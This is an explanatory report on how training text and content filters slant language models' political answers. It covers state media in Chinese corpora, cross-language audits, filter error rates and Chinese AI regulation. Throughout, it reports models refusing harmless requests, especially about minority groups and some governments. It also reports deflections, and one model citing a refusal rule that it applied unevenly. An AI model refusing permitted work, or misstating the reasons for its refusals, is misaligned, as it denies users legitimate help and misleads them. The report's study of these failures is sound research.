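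The program matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. The share ranged from 3.3% to 24.0% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, depending on the keyword, and was close to the overall rate among those that mention football or the weather. By the reasoning above, the higher figures matter more because they describe the text most similar to a political question.

Waight and colleagues note that 1.64% is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts copies of the state's text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's original pages. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12.

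Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web. A filter that removes known state outlets, like the list of banned domains that Tilde's developers used, would therefore miss most of this text.

Commercial developers do not publish their corpora, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised the state's phrases. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave the models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. They counted a continuation as memorised if the number of edits needed to turn it into the real ending was less than 40% of its length.

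The models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state's phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The state's phrases were also less predictable by a measure of entropy, so the models were not just guessing clichés. Memorisation is good evidence that a model saw the phrases in training, but it does not show that they changed the model's answers about China.

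### Adding the text and watching the answers change

To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose original corpus contained very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, with similar topics, years and lengths
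- CulturaX pages of similar length that did not match state-coordinated media

They saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and fine-tuned every copy on the same 6,706 mostly English instructions so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the fine-tuning. If the extra text had no effect, each copy would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

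After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to Chinese questions almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or general web pages also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web pages said that it is. The version trained on unscripted news called China's system a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news called it a democracy.

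The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. It spread to traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. It also appeared in English. Answers about other countries changed much less. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

An anonymous referee, whose comments *Nature* published with the paper, found the result unsurprising. The referee argued that a commercial corpus mixes propaganda with neutral and critical text, while this experiment trained a small model almost entirely on propaganda. Waight and colleagues replied that the state's share of the text is large on sensitive subjects, and that two of the three sets were not scripted propaganda, but they agreed that the experiment cannot reproduce commercial training.

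The referee is right about the size of the effect. At up to 512 tokens each, 6,400 articles come to at most 3.3 million tokens, compared with about 2 trillion in Llama 2's original pretraining. The experiment also placed the articles after all the other pretraining documents, where they had the most influence, because later training partly overwrites what a model learned earlier. The same articles scattered through the original corpus might have had much less effect. The "almost 80%" figure is how often answers became more favourable, not how much more favourable they became. As a check, GPT-4o rated whether each answer on its own reflected well on its subject, and scripted news again produced the largest rise.

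The comparison between the three sets is stronger evidence. All three versions of the model had the same amount of training, in the same language and at the same point, yet the scripted news had more effect than unscripted news on similar subjects. The wording and viewpoint of the articles therefore had an effect beyond that of the extra Chinese text.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

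If commercial models have learned from such text, the same question about China should receive a more favorable answer in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this first with GPT-3.5, in a preregistered experiment. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers, one to the Chinese version of a question and one to the English version. They read both answers in the same language, after translation, so that they could not tell which was which.

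For 70 questions about China, the judges chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The second figure averages very different results, since some of these questions produced more favourable answers in Chinese and others in English.

A repeat of the test used four models, 828 questions about six countries, and LLM judges. On questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons with Claude Sonnet, 72.6% with GPT-3.5, 84.0% with GPT-4o and 88.2% with Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the larger gap. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about the United States and Britain showed no consistent pattern. Correcting the LLM judges' errors with a sample of human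 judgements hardly changed the results.

Researchers' questions, such as whether a named leader is a dictator, may differ from what people actually ask. The fifth study therefore used 822 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. After a referee objected that WildChat's users, who volunteered their conversations, may not be typical, Waight and colleagues added 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

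In a separate sample of political requests in Chinese from WildChat, half asked for text such as school essays or work documents, and 30% sought information or opinions. Some of the slant may end up in documents that people present as their own. Waight and colleagues call this laundering because someone reading a chatbot's answer cannot see that its phrasing came from a government script, whereas a newspaper reader can see who publishes the paper.

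### Thirty-seven countries

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside China. The study covered 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkey, Poland and Denmark, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. This restriction matters because a question in Spanish, for example, draws on the press of some twenty countries. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a yearly ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

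Compared with answers in English, answers in a country's own language tended to favour its government and institutions more when its press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, the national language made little difference or produced slightly more critical answers. The pattern also appeared with other measures of press freedom. It held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

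As a further control, Waight and colleagues asked questions about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. If some languages produced more favourable text about any government, the same pattern should have appeared in these answers. It generally did not, although answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom were somewhat more favourable to China.

### Whether Chinese text is simply kinder to China

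Chinese text could favour China for reasons unrelated to state control. People may write more warmly about their own country in their own language, and a model trained on that text would give warmer answers about that country.

Ordinary patriotism explains part of the effect, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made answers about China more favourable in the experiment with Llama 2. It does not explain why scripted news had more effect than unscripted news. It also does not fit the comparison of countries, because it should make answers in Danish warmer towards Denmark and answers in Swedish warmer towards Sweden as well. These two results make state control a better explanation than language alone.

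Press freedom tends to go with wealth and democracy, and 37 countries are too few to separate the effects of the three. Chinese censors also delete criticism from ordinary web pages, so the remaining pages may be more favourable than the ones people originally wrote, and 1.64% may greatly understate the state's influence on the corpus. Training a fourth version of Llama 2 on Chinese-language news from Taiwan would help separate the effect of language from that of censorship. If it became just as favourable to Beijing as the version trained on general web pages, language rather than censorship would be the likely cause of that part of the effect.

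The audits of commercial models do not rule out another explanation. A question in Chinese suggests a Chinese user, and post-training may have taught the model to agree with what such a user probably thinks. Waight and colleagues write that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but that state control of the media best explains the results of all six.

### Newer models

The original audits used older models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3. The team has since repeated three of the studies with newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on the study's companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

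The new audit leaves out questions that a model refused in either language. In the original audit, a refusal usually lost to a substantive answer, so a difference in refusals could look like a difference in opinion. This change separates the two but removes many questions for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which a Chinese company developed, also shows a weakness of comparing languages. Its answers to Chinese prompts won only 59% of the comparisons on China, which looks like a small bias. In fact, its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language as well. It treats each combination of model and language as a competitor with a strength *s*, and estimates the strengths so that

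$$P(i\text{ is more favourable than }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise results, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first for favourability to China in both languages, with odds about 40 times those of the average model. A gap between languages can reveal a slant, but a model can be slanted without showing such a gap.

The link with press freedom also persists in the newer models, for which Messing, the co-author who built the website, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourability. He counts 38 countries, presumably because he includes China, which *Cross-National Audit* plots alongside the original 37 for reference.

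Messing also reports that newer models memorise the state's phrases at much higher rates. This is plausible because larger models generally memorise more, but a change in method may account for some of the increase. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and they received a system prompt telling them to continue the text without comment. For both groups, the scoring program searched the whole continuation for the best match, so the newer models' longer answers gave it more places to find one.

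### Vaccine schedules and stereotypes

A corpus can produce the same kind of bias even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. In a supplement, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus at what age, in months, a child should receive particular vaccine doses. They asked in the main languages of more than 59 countries, which between them have 41 different schedules, and compared the answers with each country's official schedule.

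In every language, the models most often gave the American schedule. Where a country's own schedule differs, they were more likely to give the correct local answer if most of the language's speakers live in that country. This is probably for the same reason as with state media. Text in a language spoken mainly in one country mostly describes that country's schedule, whereas text in a shared language covers many.

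Judged by factual accuracy, these errors are bias because they repeatedly favour one country's practice. The errors persisted when Waight and colleagues counted each language only once and when they included only doses for the first year of life. The study does not prove that the corpus causes the errors, since the researchers did not retrain a model with more text about local schedules.

Stereotypes can arise in the same way. If 75% of a corpus's sentences about surgeons use "he", a model that copies proportions will write "he" about 75% of the time at a temperature of 1, and more often at lower temperatures. Ceron and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2018 study of gender and ethnic stereotypes by Garg and colleagues, as evidence that gender and racial biases in models correlate strongly with the training data. They thought political positions worth testing separately because a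 political position involves a whole argument, while these other biases can consist of links between single words, such as a job and a pronoun.

### What post-training changes

The first stage of post-training usually minimises the same loss as pretraining, but on example dialogues. It therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in those dialogues. OLMo 3's dialogues contain about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Ceron and colleagues found that these dialogues expressed significantly stronger positions than the pretraining text on five of the eight policy issues, including social welfare and migration. The preference data used later did so on three.

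OLMo 3's stances leaned the same way at every training stage and differed only in strength. Their correlation with the data rose slightly, from 0.92 or 0.91 for the base model to 0.96 after training on dialogues. Some of this rise may only reflect clearer responses, because base models follow instructions poorly and often give contradictory answers. Only OLMo 3 had public data for every stage, so other models may develop differently.

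Preference training has a different target. In its usual form, it rewards answers that raters prefer and penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. The ideal result is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* before this stage, *r* is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The scores therefore multiply the odds that the model has already learned. Take the earlier odds of 3 to 1. If the majority view scores higher by an amount equal to β, the odds rise to about 8 to 1, or 89%. If the minority view scores higher by the same amount, the majority view still appears in 52% of the answers. Raters can reverse a slant from pretraining, but a mild preference may not be enough.

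Post-training can also weaken a slant. When Waight and colleagues translated their fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, the extra pretraining on state media had less effect on answers to Chinese questions. The instructions were general and weren't designed to correct the model's politics, so fine-tuning a model in a language may reduce some of what it learned from that language's press. In commercial models, however, post-training has not removed the gap between answers in Chinese and answers in English.

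Waight and colleagues point out that a company could remove the gap by translating every question into English before the model answers it. In their view, this would leave the influence of powerful institutions on the training text in place. Someone asking in Chinese would then get an answer based mainly on English text, with that text's biases instead.

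## How providers' content filters work and how they skew answers

Training determines what a model is likely to write, but the provider's filters can block some of it before it reaches the user. A filter can bias a product without adding opinions to the answers, by blocking those about one group, or on one side of a dispute, more often than others.

### Four layers of filtering

An input classifier scores the user's message before the model answers it. Many such classifiers are themselves language models. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes one, Google's ShieldGemma, which receives a written policy and a message and computes the probability that the answer to whether the message violates the policy is "Yes" rather than "No". A probability above 50% counts as a violation.

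Some refusals are trained into the model's weights and involve no separate program. Post-training makes openings such as "I can't help" probable after certain prompts, and once the model has generated those tokens, the rest of a refusal usually follows. Because the model samples tokens randomly, it may refuse a request on one run and fulfil it on the next.

An output classifier scores the draft answer, so it can stop a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. It can also stop a harmless answer that describes violence.

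A topic block, the crudest layer, compares the text with a list of names or subjects and returns a stock reply when it finds a match, whatever the user wanted to know. A provider can add or remove an entry without retraining anything.

| Layer | Text it checks | What the user sees | Included in downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The user's message, sometimes with earlier turns | An error or a notice instead of an answer | No |
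| Trained refusal | The whole prompt, including the system prompt | A refusal, usually in varying words, or a deflection | Yes |
| Output classifier | The draft answer, often with the question | A notice, sometimes after part of the answer has appeared | No |
| Topic block | The message, the draft answer or both | The same stock reply every time | No |

Anyone who downloads Meta's Llama gets the refusals trained into the model but not the filters around Meta's own products. Meta publishes its Llama Guard 3 classifier separately, and whoever runs Llama decides whether to add it. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that chatbots' web interfaces consistently moderate more strictly than the APIs that most audits use. Separate filters are the obvious explanation, though a hidden system prompt could have the same effect.

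### Thresholds and errors

A classifier scores each text, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold chosen by the provider. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate, so lowering both requires a better classifier.

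In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. One test used ToxiGen, a set of machine-written sentences about minority groups. Perspective API, a Google service that many platforms have used, flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Yet it scored a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold for flagging would have caught much more of the hate.

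On HateXplain, a set of short, explicit posts, the same service flagged 42.3% of the harmless texts. A filter's false positive rate therefore depends on the kind of text it screens, and a vendor's overall figure may be far off for any one group of users.

Small tests also make false positive rates uncertain. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compares three filter designs on the same 238 harmless prompts and reports false positive rates of 35.71%, 5.88% and 0.42%. The third filter wrongly blocked only one prompt, but its true rate could be as high as 2.3%, or 23,000 wrongful blocks per million harmless prompts.

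If harmful messages are rare, most of the messages a filter blocks are harmless, even if the filter is accurate. Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful messages and 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it correctly blocks 950 and wrongly blocks 9,990, so 91% of its blocks are mistakes.

### Why one threshold treats groups differently

A provider might apply the same threshold to everyone and consider that fair. But the false positive rate also depends on how much of the text about a group is harmful. Let *p* be that share. The filter correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR) of all texts about the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, then for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of harmless texts, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive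 rate:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention to this identity in 2017. If *p* differs between two groups, an imperfect classifier cannot have equal values of PPV, FNR and FPR in both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a given score means the same probability in both groups. At a threshold of 0.50, the false positive rate is 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B. From these figures, the formula gives a *p* of about 50% in A and 30% in B. Lowering B's threshold to 0.30 makes the false positive rates nearly equal, but only by raising B's to 26.9%.

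Something similar happens with speech about minorities, because people who write hateful posts name their targets. Hartmann and colleagues searched HateXplain for sentences with neutral identity terms and found that 85% of them carried a hate label. A classifier trained on text like this learns that the word "gay" predicts hate. That is correct on average within such a dataset, but it leads the classifier to misjudge a gay man's post about his wedding.

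### From unequal errors to unequal answers

Suppose a filter blocks 4% of harmless prompts about one group and 1% of harmless prompts about another. Most users would notice little, since at least 96% of harmless prompts about either group get through. But if the errors are independent, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts about the first group has a 56% chance of having at least one blocked, compared with 18% for the second group.

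Filters can also change the balance of opinion. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of critical and favourable answers about a government, and an output filter removes 30% of the critical ones and 5% of the favourable ones. Out of 100 answers, 35 critical and 47.5 favourable ones pass on average. The split is now 42% critical to 58% favourable, although the filter does not edit the answers. In general, filtering multiplies the odds of a critical answer by the ratio of the two pass rates, here 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74.

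Filtering also compounds a slant from training. If 75% of the model's answers were favourable before filtering, the same filter would raise that share to 80%. A researcher who studied only the answers that passed the filter could easily attribute the whole slant to the corpus.

### Speech about identity groups

Several recent audits have found that moderation systems over-block text about minorities. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested five services in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* and found that they wrongly flag identity-related speech more often than other speech. The services tend to mislabel text about disability as concerning self-harm or health, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful.

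Such a difference could arise because the texts about one group are harder to judge. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the identity term in a sentence, for example from the majority group's name to a minority's. Terms for most minorities raised the hate score. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ terms and weak or absent for Asian and Latino ones, and OpenAI's service showed the least bias. In one extreme case, Google's text moderation service classed 385 of 400 unaltered sentences about Jews as toxic, although half were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless sentences.

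Models trained to refuse harmful requests can also refuse harmless ones more often when they mention certain groups. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 downloadable models without any outside filter. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jews and 11.5% of those about Latinos. When a user said they were proud to be Jewish, an earlier version, Llama-3-8B, replied that it would not produce anything discriminatory.

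Chance cannot explain these gaps, with roughly 10,000 harmless prompts for each group. Labelling errors might explain part of them, because human reviewers have checked only a fraction of ToxiGen and some of its "harmless" sentences may be hostile. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.5% of the prompts in BOLD, which are drawn from Wikipedia.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are a harder case. Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems and four general models on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the relevant community. They measured how well each system agreed with those judgments using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all three slurs, κ ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur that Black communities have reclaimed,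 it was negative for nearly every system. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

This test is severe because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a filter usually cannot determine from a short post, and because WildGuard was built to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. But a chatbot's filter often has just as little information about who is writing, so the same difficulty arises there.

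Adding an exception to the policy helps only partly. When Chance and Chang specified in ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language was not a violation, its scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. It wrongly flagged fewer harmless posts but became more likely to miss real abuse, much as it would with a higher threshold.

Some false positives have nothing to do with identity. *GLiGuard* (2026) traces many of its classifier's errors to figurative uses of words such as "punish" or "burn it down". Others are errors in the benchmark, which labels some prompts safe when it was reasonable to flag them. Measured false positive rates can therefore be too high as well as too low.

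Providers also disagree about what counts as hate. In a comparison reported by the Annenberg School for Communication, its researchers Fasching and Lelkes gave seven moderation systems the same artificial sentences about many groups. The systems agreed more closely on race, gender and sexual orientation than on education, class or personal interests. Whether a sentence gets through may therefore depend on which vendor an application's builder chose.

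### Open refusals and silent omissions

Filters can also affect what people learn about politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models to requests for information about 2,371 political figures. The requests were in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. Another language model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia page and marked 3.3% of the answers as refusals and 8.8% as describing someone else.

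Noels and colleagues used the form of a refusal to infer which layer produced it. They treated error messages and canned refusals, meaning identical text in reply to different questions, as a sign of a separate filter, and attributed refusals in varying words to training. By this method, all 14 models had trained refusals, but only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. Canned refusals came only from the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT and, rarely, from Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. When asked about Hunter Biden in Russian, for example, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and gave a link to a search engine.

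Treating a stock refusal as a sign of a separate filter is sensible but not foolproof, because post-training can also teach a model to use stock phrases. In a later study by the Oversight Board, Llama 4 Maverick often replied only "I can't help with that", even though the researchers had switched off the separate filters.

Refusals often concerned people from the model's home country. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when prompted in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Its refusal rate was much higher than with most filters off, but the two tests used different versions of the model, so the filters may not account for the whole gap. Many other models showed no clear tendency to protect their own country's politicians.

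A model can also leave something out without refusing to answer. Noels and colleagues looked for accusations and praise that at least 80% of the models mentioned about a person, such as responsibility for a war crime or a contribution to human rights, and recorded which models left them out. In English, for each of 310 people from developed countries other than the United States, at least 80% of the models accused the person of the same crime. GPT-4o omitted such an accusation for 9% of these people.

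Omissions are harder to interpret than refusals. Claude, YandexGPT and Wenxiaoyan omitted more than most models, but they also wrote shorter answers, and a short biography has to leave things out. Omissions are also judged against a consensus that comes mostly from Western models, so a Russian or Chinese model that prioritizes different facts will appear to be suppressing information. An omission is better evidence of bias when a model leaves out accusations against one country's politicians but includes similar ones against another's in answers of the same length.

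### When a refusal means that the model does not know

Some apparent refusals only admit ignorance or point out an ambiguity. In the study by Noels and colleagues, one request misspelled the name of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, and Mistral's model replied that it relied only on its training data. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that the name could mean the Irish revolutionary or the American astronaut. The evaluating model marked both answers as refusals.

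Developers want a model to decline to answer when it lacks information about a person, because otherwise it will often make up a biography. Training text contains less about minor politicians and less in smaller languages, so models will decline more often in those cases. This is still bias if it repeatedly disadvantages one country's figures, but it comes from the training text, so removing a filter would not correct it.

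Noels and colleagues object that even a model that knows little about someone could have invented an answer, so a refusal may reflect extra caution about certain people. Confirming this would require comparing the refusal rate with the rate for equally obscure people from elsewhere. The evidence for filtering is stronger if the model gives someone's birthplace and the offices they held but declines to describe their trial. An explicit safety error is stronger evidence still, because a lack of knowledge does not trigger one.

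### Three months of OpenAI's refusals

A single audit cannot show whether a provider changes its filters, so Dai, Lurie and colleagues built a system that repeats the same test every week or two (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and asked models to repeat each page. Repeating a page requires no knowledge of its topic, so lack of knowledge doesn't justify a refusal. They also sent the pages directly to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier.

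From July to September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, while the moderation endpoint flagged 2.4%. Earlier research suggests that ChatGPT shows an answer only if the model writes it and the endpoint does not flag it. With GPT-5, ChatGPT would then withhold between 2.4% and 3.6% of the pages. The lower figure applies if the endpoint flags every page that GPT-5 refuses, and the higher figure applies if it flags none of them.

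The drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 fits OpenAI's description of GPT-5 as less prone to refuse, but almost all of the drop comes from refusals that cited length. GPT-4.1 gave length as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, and GPT-5 in only 5.2%. Without those cases, the refusal rates are almost equal, at about 1.2% and 1.1%. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was the real reason, because GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long, yet on more than 380 occasions it repeated a longer page. They also left out answers that neither repeated the text nor openly refused, which they describe as increasingly common in newer models like GPT-5. Part of the decline may therefore be a shift from refusal to deflection.

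Violence accounted for 81.5% of the endpoint's flags. The flagged pages included ones about police dramas, human rights abuses in Turkmenistan and the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. A filter aimed at gore can therefore restrict history and news, and will affect countries with violent recent histories more than others.

Some refusal rates changed without announcement. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against the distribution of abortion pills. Dai and colleagues suggest that political pressure might have contributed, but they call this speculation.

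The evidence for pressure is weak. Each topic has only about ten pages, and the rise on abortion came from two of them. With 52 categories and several models, some jumps will coincide with news by chance. To check for random variation, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, but never refused "Skilled worker", so the refusals were systematic at that point. But the researchers had no such test from before the change, and GPT-4.1 had repeated the anti-abortion page in earlier single runs, so it is hard to tell how much its behaviour had shifted.

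### Requests to criticise political leaders

In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether models protect some governments more than others. In March 2026, researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising authority. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

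The models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. These figures include some deflections, such as a limerick without any criticism. If users asked for the same number of flyers and limericks about each group, 43% of the resulting texts would target the restrictive governments. Refusal rates varied widely between models, as the figures for eight of them show.

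| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but at nearly equal rates. It was therefore less biased, by the standard of equal treatment, than Gemini 3 Pro, which refused less often overall. The two Gemini models differed sharply from each other, although the same company makes both.

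The researchers used APIs with the cloud providers' safety filters switched off, sent every request in English from Australia, and gave all the models the same short system prompt. The refusals therefore probably came from the models' weights. The test cannot show whether pretraining or post-training produced them, and the Oversight Board does not identify the cause.

Sympathy for the restrictive governments is an unlikely explanation for the refusals, because when the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, but every answer it gave on whether to support a restrictive government or its leaders was no. The models also tended to advise against joining protests in restrictive countries, often because of the danger to protesters. The same caution could explain many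 of the refused flyers.

Speech laws alone do not explain the results either. Taiwan protects political speech, but its refusal rate was the fifth highest of the ten, with especially high rates in the Claude models. Models may have learned to treat certain subjects as sensitive, whatever the local law. The sample also includes only ten places, all chosen by hand, so the 20-point gap might differ with another selection.

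Models' explanations for their refusals are little help in detecting uneven filtering. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president, writing that its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country", but it made flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III in all five attempts. A user who saw only the refusal could not tell that the rule was applied unevenly.

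### What filters prevent and what they cost

Providers have good reason to filter, because models can reproduce the hatred, false claims and dangerous instructions they learn from the web, and no human can check each answer before it appears. Al Hasan and Biswas report that DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a set of borderline requests, but complied with 29.7% of the harmful ones. Llama-3-8B complied with only 0.3% of the harmful prompts but refused 11.1% of the harmless ones.

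Filters also miss more abuse against some groups than others. Hartmann and colleagues found that most services often let hate speech against disabled people through, especially when it contained no slurs. Al Hasan and Biswas reach a similar conclusion about trained refusals, but their figures support it less well because it rests largely on one model, Airavata, which complied with 9% of the hateful prompts about mental disability. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with hateful prompts about this group less often than with those about any other.

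Providers also have more reason to avoid harmful answers than wrongful refusals, because a harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit or a scandal, whereas a wrongful refusal usually wastes some of one user's time. As a result, a company can suppress lawful speech to avoid liability, a practice for which Dai and colleagues cite the term "collateral censorship". For instance, GPT-5 declined to repeat Wikipedia's page on the Weinstein effect because the allegations in it could be defamatory.

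A model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of complying with harmful ones (*r* = −0.03), and Qwen-2.5-7B kept both below 1% on OR-Bench. The rates for harmful compliance are less certain than those for refusals, because the two LLM judges often disagreed about partial or hedged answers. Even so, the differences between models are large enough to suggest that better training can reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving a threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

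The case for filtering is also stronger for some subjects than for others. Evidence that refusals prevent hateful or dangerous answers does not justify refusing to write a limerick about one king while writing one about another. A provider could argue that a flyer is riskier in Bangkok than in London, but it should then state that rule and apply it consistently. The Oversight Board asks companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped a refusal. Hartmann and colleagues ask moderation services to give better guidance on thresholds and be more open about their limitations. If these services published false positive rates for each group, application developers could see which groups the errors affect before choosing a threshold.

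## Political refusals in models developed in China

Chinese law requires AI providers to restrict political content, so models developed in China are the clearest case of filtering on a government's behalf. The law applies to both the filters and the training text, so their effects are hard to separate.

### What the Interim Measures require

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. It also covers obscenity, discrimination and false information, as content rules in many countries do. The political terms are much vaguer than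 these. The Measures do not define what harms the nation's image, and a provider that misjudges this risks a warning, suspension of its service or, in serious cases, prosecution.

Other articles require providers to use training data from lawful sources and to explain those sources to inspectors on request. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Models not offered to the mainland public are exempt.

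The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces these rules. According to a Carnegie Endowment report cited by Pan and Xu in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the regulator's audits focus on answers to politically sensitive questions. The regulator also ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. It reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that two other companies had improved their software for blocking political and pornographic content.

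### From broad terms to pass marks

Since 2023, regulators have turned these terms into a test. In February 2024, they issued a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

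CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by a Bratislava think tank, describes the main requirements. A provider must submit 2,000 test questions and keep a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of the test questions, and a refusal can count as acceptable. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, assessors also test the model on 300 questions from a bank of questions it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those 300.

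Developers have reason to aim above the 95% pass mark for refusing forbidden questions, because a model that refuses at exactly that rate would fail a 300-question test by chance more than two times in five. The 5% limit on refusing harmless questions should discourage unnecessary refusals, but CEIAS thinks that companies probably write those questions themselves, in which case they can avoid anything close to politics. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published an English translation of the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

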